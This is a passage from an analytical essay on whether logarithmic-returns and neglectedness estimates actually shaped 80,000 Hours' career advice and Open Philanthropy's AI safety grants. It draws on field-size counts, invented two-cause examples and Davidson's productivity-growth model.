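The second step also depends on logarithmic returns more than it might seem to. Even if 1,000 times the effort gives a good chance of success, nearly all of that chance could come from the last few doublings. Another commenter gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on developing and distributing one, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't help much, because neither sum could pay for billions of doses. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would. The commenter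 called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption to use until one knows something about the structure of the problem.

Kwa defended the range for cases of real ignorance. If a school student has spent 100 hours on a maths problem of unknown difficulty without solving it, the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is probably still above 1%, because the student might find a trick. Kwa's opponent thought the chance could reasonably be lower if the student had tried every available method and couldn't learn new ones, but kept changing their mind about which case was more like real research.

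Very neglected problems are perhaps the most likely to fall outside the range. One person who investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause found no organisation working on it, and so had nowhere to give money. The same circumstance can give a cause a high neglectedness score and a low tractability score, and an assessor who assumes ordinary tractability will then overrate it.

### Two causes and two curves

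A small invented example shows how much depends on the curve. Causes X and Y are equally important. People have done 100 researcher-years of work on X and 1,000 on Y. Under logarithmic returns, let each doubling solve 10% of either problem. For an S-curve, let

share solved = R²/(R² + M²)

where R is cumulative effort and M is the effort needed to solve half the problem. If M is 1,000, returns increase until about 577 researcher-years and then diminish.

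| Curve | Solved by one more researcher-year on X | Solved by one more researcher-year on Y | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.144% | 0.0144% | X, by a factor of 10 |
| S-shaped, with M known to be 1,000 | 0.0196% | 0.05% | Y, by a factor of 2.6 |
| S-shaped, with M equally likely to be 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 | 0.135% | 0.0135% | X, by a factor of 10 |

Replacing the logarithmic curve with an S-curve reverses the order if we know where the S-curve rises. But if nobody knows, averaging over the possibilities gives almost exactly the same answer as the logarithmic curve, as Shulman's reply suggests it should.

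The average assumes that people can't tell how far each field has got. If they can see that X is only 1% solved, then M for X can't be 10 or 100, because otherwise at least half of the problem would already be solved. If they can also see that Y is half solved, then M for Y must be 1,000, and Y is the better choice again. AI safety has no agreed measure of how much of the problem is solved, so it is hard to say which of these situations applies.

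The best choice also depends on how much someone can contribute. One commenter on Šimčikas's post suggested that neglectedness should take account of the size of the investment, since a large one can cover the set-up costs. With M known to be 1,000, an individual acting alone should join Y. A funder who could pay for 900 researcher-years should build up X instead, because that would solve 49% of X but only 28% of Y.

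## How far the estimates influenced career advice and grants

The debate about returns curves mattered in practice only if the people giving advice and money acted on that kind of reasoning. A decision-maker's mention of neglectedness is weak evidence that they did, because they may have decided for other reasons and found it a convenient explanation. It is better evidence if they used an estimate in the calculation behind a decision. The best evidence would be a change of course after an estimate changed, which would be hard to explain if the estimate had played no part.

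AI safety is a good test of whether advisers used the rule of logarithmic returns, because the field has grown about tenfold since 80,000 Hours scored it in 2017. Under that rule, each newcomer is now worth a tenth as much, other things being equal. Advisers who relied on it should have either changed their advice or explained what had offset the drop.

### How large the field has become

80,000 Hours has published a figure for the number of people working on AI safety with each of its main profiles of AI risk. Wiblin estimated in 2017 that there were fewer than 100. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, August 2022) put the number at around 300, with a 90% interval of about 100 to 1,500. The next profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, July 2025), cites an outside count of 1,100. Benjamin Todd used a similar figure in 80,000 Hours' 2026 ranking of problems,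 also published in his newsletter as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*.

| Year | People | Annual spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | $3 million | Wiblin |
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | $9 million | Wiblin |
| 2020 | – | $50 million | Hilton |
| 2022 | About 300 | – | Hilton |
| 2025 | 1,100, or "a few thousand" on a broader definition | – | Fenwick and Qureshi |
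| 2026 | About 1,000 on alignment and control | Up to $1 billion | 80,000 Hours |

The 2025 count is probably the best available, because it is based on staff estimates for individual organisations. It comes to about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work. Fenwick and Qureshi think it may be too low, since it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Their guess of a few thousand people covers all major risks from AI, not only the risk that AI systems seek power.

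The count is less useful for measuring growth because it uses each organisation's present staff numbers for earlier years, which makes the field look too large in those years.

Some people would draw the boundary much more narrowly. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Olson relied on a rough estimate of how AI companies divide their staff.

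Spending seems to have grown about 100-fold since 2017, much faster than staff. On 80,000 Hours' scoring tables, the neglectedness of AI safety has therefore fallen from 8 points to 6 when measured by people, but to 4 when measured by money. The $1 billion spending figure is a deliberately high estimate, so part of this gap may not be real. For someone choosing a career, the number of people may be the better measure. Wiblin reported in 2017 that the field had more funding than it could use and too few researchers, and in that situation extra money doesn't make an extra researcher less valuable.

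### Higher risk, shorter timelines and clearer projects

Between 2017 and 2022, a higher risk estimate almost exactly offset the field's growth. The 2017 scores imply a 3.2% risk and a 1% cut in that risk per doubling. On those figures, one more person averted about 3.2 microdooms. Hilton put the risk at around 10% and called the problem "moderately tractable" without giving a number. If a doubling still cut the risk by 1%, one more person in a field of 300 averted about 3.3 microdooms.

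With 1,000 people and the same risk and solvability, the figure falls to 1 microdoom. Returning to 3.2 microdooms would require a risk of 32% or a gain of 3.2% per doubling. Fenwick, Qureshi and Todd all acknowledge that the field has grown, but none of them recalculates what a newcomer achieves. Fenwick and Qureshi add that the field is still far smaller than environmental protection, where the Nature Conservancy alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. This comparison supports choosing AI safety over environmental work, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer to AI safety achieves as much as one did in 2017.

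80,000 Hours gives several factors that could offset the growth. The most direct is that the risk may be higher than people used to think. Fenwick and Qureshi say that very powerful AI now seems significantly closer, and that this probably raises the risk because there is less time to solve the problems. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Todd considers 5% too low but doesn't give his own figure in the 80,000 Hours ranking.

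Shorter timelines also help in a way that 80,000 Hours doesn't calculate, because they raise a newcomer's share of all the work done before advanced AI arrives. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety now and that the field grows by 20% a year. Leaving past work aside:

| Time until advanced AI | Researcher-years by then | Share supplied by one newcomer who stays throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 187,000 | 0.011% |
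| 5 years | 7,400 | 0.067% |

The newcomer's share is about six times larger if AI arrives in five years, but only four times larger for someone who first needs two years of training. A change of timelines on this scale is plausible. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting website Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away to five since 2020. So the logarithmic rule could itself justify much of the continued enthusiasm for AI safety, provided that a given share of the total work still achieves as much when everyone has less time.

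Another possible offset is that researchers now have clearer problems to work on. In 2017, Wiblin said nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow. In the 80,000 Hours ranking, Todd says researchers can now choose from many specific projects that would probably reduce the risk slightly, and he links to a long list of ideas from Coefficient Giving. This could plausibly have raised the gain per doubling from 1% to 3%, but nobody has measured either figure.

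80,000 Hours also compares safety spending with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in making AI more powerful. By this measure, safety was no less neglected in 2022 than in 2017. Wiblin estimated in 2017 that work on advancing AI received over 100 times as much money as safety work. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, which covers the 2022 profile, gives a ratio of about 1,000.

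The logarithmic formula counts only work on the safety problem itself, so it leaves out the ratio of AI development spending to safety spending. That ratio matters if safety researchers have to finish before advanced AI is built. But in that case, AI development spending already affects the value of an additional safety researcher through the level of risk and the deadline, so including it under neglectedness would count it twice.

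Together, these offsets could easily amount to a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours gives good reasons to think that the value of a newcomer hasn't fallen as much as the growth of the field suggests, but doesn't show that it hasn't fallen.

### How the advice changed

The 2025 profile presents the case for AI risk in five steps. The first four are about the danger: people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, those systems may seek power, they could succeed in disempowering humanity, and developers may deploy them without enough safeguards. The fifth is about whether the work is neglected and tractable, and Fenwick and Qureshi give no solvability score there.

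Todd relies more on neglectedness in the 2026 ranking. He describes how 80,000 Hours moved from poverty in rich countries to global health, then to factory farming and existential risks, by looking for problems that were larger and received less attention. Because AI risks receive under 1% as much investment as global health and could be existential, he considers work on them "plausibly another 100 times more impactful".

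Todd's comparison applies relative spending directly to career advice, although the arithmetic is loose. If both problems were equally solvable, the logarithmic rule would give AI an advantage of more than 100 times from the difference in spending, before counting its larger scale. Todd's factor of 100 therefore seems to allow for the possibility that AI risk is harder to reduce or that the estimates are too extreme.

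The ranking also depends on how much the field has grown. Todd notes that AI risks have become less neglected and asks whether stranger problems might now be more pressing, as AI safety was in 2015. 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics nearly level at the top of its list. It adds that the right person could do even more good by pioneering an issue such as the moral status of digital minds, which only a handful of people work on.

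In 2020, Will MacAskill argued for staying with AI safety because effective altruists had already built up the field. More recently, he argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that people who go into neglected areas such as AI rights or AI-enabled coups would generally be more valuable than additional people in technical safety or safety governance. He says that AI safety now has its own institutions and fellowships, and that some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, including equity.

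This is the clearest case of advice changing as a field became less neglected. But crowding isn't MacAskill's only reason, because he also thinks these other areas are at least as important in total as technical alignment and biological risks. Nor does he apply the logarithmic rule mechanically. These areas have few organisations for newcomers to join, so he expects most people to pursue other careers for now and perhaps switch later, which is closer to the S-curve he described in 2020.

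80,000 Hours moved further towards AI while the field was growing. It had ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, and in March 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. The announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gives three main reasons: AGI by 2030 is plausible, people can still influence it before laws and norms are in place, and 80,000 Hours can help more people do so. It also mentions the "fairly limited amount of work" on reducing the risks, but doesn't estimate what one more researcher would achieve.

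80,000 Hours became more focused on AI as the field grew, because its view of timelines had changed. If the size of the field had been the main factor, it should have become less focused on AI. The shift is consistent with the framework, in which urgency can outweigh crowding, but it isn't evidence that 80,000 Hours used the framework's numbers to decide.

The change also makes later corrections less likely. 80,000 Hours said that it would do little or no research on careers in areas unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that this would make those areas more neglected. It said that it might reconsider if, for example, it learned something new about the path of AI or its own ability to have an impact. It didn't say how large the AI safety field would have to be to count as too crowded.

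One critic said that 80,000 Hours was effectively declaring the analysis finished. Koehler, who had edited the 2022 profile as the organisation's website director, replied that people and organisations have always needed to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good. Aiming at one is reasonable for an organisation with limited staff, but the comparison between AI safety and other causes has to be repeated as they grow or shrink, and 80,000 Hours was one of the few organisations that published such comparisons.

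### What persuaded people to change careers

80,000 Hours says in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* that it has helped over 1,000 people shift their careers towards reducing these risks. That is about as many people as the 2025 count found in the whole field, though some of those 80,000 Hours helped may work in roles outside that count, and some would have entered the field anyway.

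It is much harder to tell which argument persuaded them. The 2026 ranking describes the case of Neel Nanda, who was a mathematics undergraduate expecting to go into finance or take a master's degree. He had heard of AI safety but didn't see it as something he could work on, and he was sceptical of longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally.

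Nanda says that talking to 80,000 Hours helped him see AI safety as a more concrete and realistic career. He also came to believe that AGI was a risk to people alive today. In this account, he doesn't mention how many people already worked in the field or how returns change as more people join. This is one success story that 80,000 Hours chose to publish, so other people may well have given neglectedness more weight.

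In 2022, a reader asked why only 300 people worked on AI safety. Hilton replied that one bottleneck was a shortage of mentors, because the field had barely existed ten years earlier. Nanda has since mentored many less experienced researchers. In a field with few mentors, an early entrant who later trains others can add much more value than their own research suggests, and later entrants may find it easier to become productive.

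### Why Open Philanthropy entered AI safety

In 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy was making AI a major priority for the year. He used the same three factors as 80,000 Hours and rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. He didn't multiply the factors together, estimate the effect of doubling the field or assume any particular returns curve.

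Karnofsky's argument depends most on his estimate of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the stakes were high enough to make up for the up to 90% chance that it wouldn't arrive in that time.

Karnofsky based his case that AI risk was neglected on who was already working on it. Apart from Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy knew of no private funder of similar size focused on the problem. Leading AI researchers had little incentive to study the risks, and few institutions with policy expertise did so. Karnofsky concluded that Open Philanthropy could fill gaps that others would leave. Whether a grant would duplicate someone else's is easier to check than whether returns are logarithmic.

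He saw few projects ready for funding, which is nearly the opposite of what the logarithmic rule implies for a small field. He hesitated because he expected the work to take a lot of senior staff time before Open Philanthropy could make large grants. He went ahead partly because philanthropists can support a field through its slow early years, so that it has more people and better institutions when they become important. An early grant would then be valuable largely because it made later work more productive.

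Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been about tractability. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that current technical work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because he came to think transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and because conversations about open technical problems convinced him there was useful work to do.

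Open Philanthropy also asked 35 AI researchers it didn't know well for their views, and spoke to 25 of them. Their responses made it slightly more optimistic, but Karnofsky still worried that the organization was in an "echo chamber", with close advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its opinions.

Open Philanthropy had close links with the people who made the Oxford estimates. Daniel Dewey, who built the 2015 calculator with Cotton-Barratt, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. By the time of the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), he was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for this area, so someone who knew the logarithmic model well was helping to choose the grants. But neither the 2016 explanation nor Dewey's new job shows that Open Philanthropy used the calculator to decide how much to spend.

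The data on falling research productivity can't have influenced the original decision, because the economists' working paper came out a year later.

The grants soon became large for such a small field. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2017 grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The OpenAI grant alone was over three times Wiblin's estimate of all AI safety spending that year. OpenAI was developing AI as well as studying its risks, so the field's neglectedness score could change by more than a point depending on how much of such a grant counts as safety spending, and in which years.

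### Where falling productivity entered the funder's arithmetic

Open Philanthropy did use the economists' evidence elsewhere. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022) estimated how much good Open Philanthropy would do by funding research and development in general, to inform grants for global health and wellbeing.

Davidson starts with a simplified example. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on R&D, which raises productivity by 1% a year. An extra $20 billion is 1% of that spending, so productivity rises by 1.01% instead, and everyone's income is 0.01% higher from then on. For 8 billion people over 50 years, this comes to

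8 billion × 50 × 0.01% = 400 million × 10%

which is as good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for one year. Giving the $20 billion to people who live on $500 a year would do exactly the same amount of good, because $50 raises one such person's income by 10%.

The full model drops the assumption that the gain lasts unchanged. Davidson uses an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that each doubling of productivity makes new ideas about five times as hard to find, where an "idea" is whatever raises productivity by 1%. The benefit of extra research then fades, because today's researchers find some of the easier ideas that later researchers would have found anyway. Davidson says in a note that one more researcher-year yields new ideas roughly in proportion to 1/(total researcher-years so far), the same form as in the Oxford models.

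The fading makes a large difference. If the gain never faded, Davidson's discount rate of 0.2% a year would make the total benefit worth about 500 times the first year's. Fivefold harder ideas per doubling correspond to an exponent of 2.4, so with productivity growing by 1% a year, cumulative effort has to grow by 2.4% a year. The benefit of an extra researcher-year then shrinks by 2.4% a year too, and the total is only

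1/(0.024 + 0.002) ≈ 38

times the first year's benefit. This illustration assumes steady growth. In Davidson's own scenario the population levels off, so research grows more slowly and the benefit takes longer to fade.

Davidson also attributes only 40% of productivity growth to R&D, and assumes that a 10% gain at the technological frontier eventually raises productivity around the world by 7%, because people in low-income countries may never get the full benefit. After these and other adjustments, $20 billion of research does as much good as raising 180 million people's incomes by 10% for a year. Per dollar, that is 45 times as good as giving money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. By the same measure, giving cash to people who earn $500 a year is 100 times as good, and Open Philanthropy's tentative minimum for grants in global health and wellbeing was 1,000 times.

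Percentages are an appropriate unit here, though they cause many problems when people apply the chip data to other causes. Davidson assumes that a 10% rise in income is equally valuable to anyone, whatever they earn. Each 1% gain in productivity is then worth about the same as the last, so a curve that is logarithmic in percentage terms is also logarithmic in welfare. No similar argument connects a measured percentage to the good that AI safety research does.

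The estimate could plausibly affect grants, though Davidson was unsure how much weight it deserved. It made Open Philanthropy sceptical that speeding up innovation should be society's main priority. It also suggested that indirect methods, such as campaigning for more skilled immigration, might still be good enough to fund. The model gives an average for all research, so a funder who could pick unusually good projects might do much better.

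Davidson's model leaves out the possibility that research increases catastrophic risks, as well as a future in which advanced AI greatly speeds up research. Davidson says that in such a future, Open Philanthropy saw a stronger case for reducing the risks from AI than for hastening its arrival. Open Philanthropy used the productivity data in its calculations about economic growth, but the report doesn't include an estimate of the marginal value of AI safety to compare with the result.

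### A grant to model returns in AI safety

One grant paid for an estimate of that marginal value. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, recommended $119,670 for a project led by Cotton-Barratt at the Centre for Effective Altruism. For comparison, Wiblin estimated that all spending on AI safety in 2015 came to $3 million.

Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a project to model the cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety, allowing for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive and how it would work. The researchers planned to take probabilities for AI timelines from existing work and ask experts about other inputs. They would also study how well people had predicted the right responses to earlier challenges, to estimate how "near-sighted"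 researchers are about distant problems. They planned to produce a joint probability distribution and recommendations for researchers and policymakers.

A later Future of Life Institute interview, *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, describes later work by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, including Dalton's mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. The model was meant to answer questions such as whether a donor would reduce existential risk more by funding technical or strategy research. It worked best for technical research, where it is easier to tell whether a project has succeeded. Work on ethics or strategy might be just as important, but its effects were hard to quantify.

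Cotton-Barratt also gave a talk on near-sightedness. He said that if AI was five years away, researchers should perhaps concentrate on essential work such as making systems more transparent. If it was 30 years away, they would have time for more theoretical research but a worse idea of what would turn out to be useful.

The most specific advice in the interview comes from a colleague, Seb Farquhar, who analysed spending on AI safety. Farquhar found that strategy, outreach and policy work hadn't kept up with the growth of the field, and suggested more master's and PhD courses in AI strategy and policy. Farquhar could have reached this advice from the spending figures without a returns curve, because it is based on which work within the field was relatively neglected.

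The Future of Life Institute interview gives no estimate of what another dollar or researcher would achieve, and mentions no grant or appointment that followed from Dalton's model. The project may have influenced people through conversations, especially since they all knew one another. Open Philanthropy had helped Musk fund the programme that the project's grant came from, so it was paying for this kind of research before it made AI a major priority. But the published record doesn't show that any funder acted on the project's model of marginal returns.

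The project was also designed for choosing between types of AI safety work. Even if its recommendations had been followed exactly, they would have changed how the field spent its money but not whether people chose AI safety over malaria or cancer.

### Other reasons the field grew

A simpler explanation for the growth is that people became more worried about AI. Both organisations knew about the problem when it was much more neglected, but neither made it a priority then. Wiblin says 80,000 Hours was sceptical when it first encountered these ideas in 2009 and became more concerned as it read more. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that developers could build AI systems as passive tools instead of agents with their own goals, but later changed his view significantly.

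AI safety had even fewer researchers in 2009 and 2012 than in 2016, so a low headcount wasn't enough to persuade either organisation. They were persuaded when their views changed on how serious the problem was, how soon it might arrive and whether anyone could do useful work on it. Neglectedness may still have been necessary for Open Philanthropy's decision, because Karnofsky would have had much less reason to think it was needed if thousands of researchers had already been working on AI safety in 2016.

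Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than humans, probably contributed to this change of view. Wiblin interviewed Bostrom for the 2017 profile and recommended the book to readers who wanted to learn more. Karnofsky cites it as an example of strategic work on AI risk. Both organisations therefore took the book seriously, but it is unclear from these references how much of their concern came from it.

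There is better evidence that progress in AI influenced the timing. In the 2026 ranking, 80,000 Hours links its 2016 decision to a neural network's victory at the board game Go that year, which came much sooner than expected. Its 2025 change of strategy followed several years of rapid progress in language models. Progress also brought commercial money into the field, and people can take well-paid safety jobs at AI companies without having heard of cause prioritisation.

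Several important donors were concerned about AI for their own reasons, and their giving did not depend on 80,000 Hours' scores. Musk paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was already one of the largest donors when Wiblin interviewed him for the 2017 profile. Timelines Wiki records that people who had become rich through cryptocurrency also gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, when prices rose sharply. Funding could therefore rise simply because existing supporters had more to give.

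The account 80,000 Hours gives of its influence also emphasises the risk. 80,000 Hours (2020) says in its introduction to a podcast interview with the researcher Ben Garfinkel that the arguments for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. Garfinkel supported the continued growth of AI safety but thought the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny. If those arguments motivated most of the donations and career changes, errors in them would matter more than errors in the returns curve.

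It is also hard to separate the influence of advice from that of funding. Coefficient Giving has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, giving over $20 million up to 2025, according to the *80,000 Hours* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. It therefore funded both the advice to enter AI safety and some of the jobs there. People who followed the advice might have done so because the field was neglected, because they thought AI was dangerous, or because they could now be paid to work on it.
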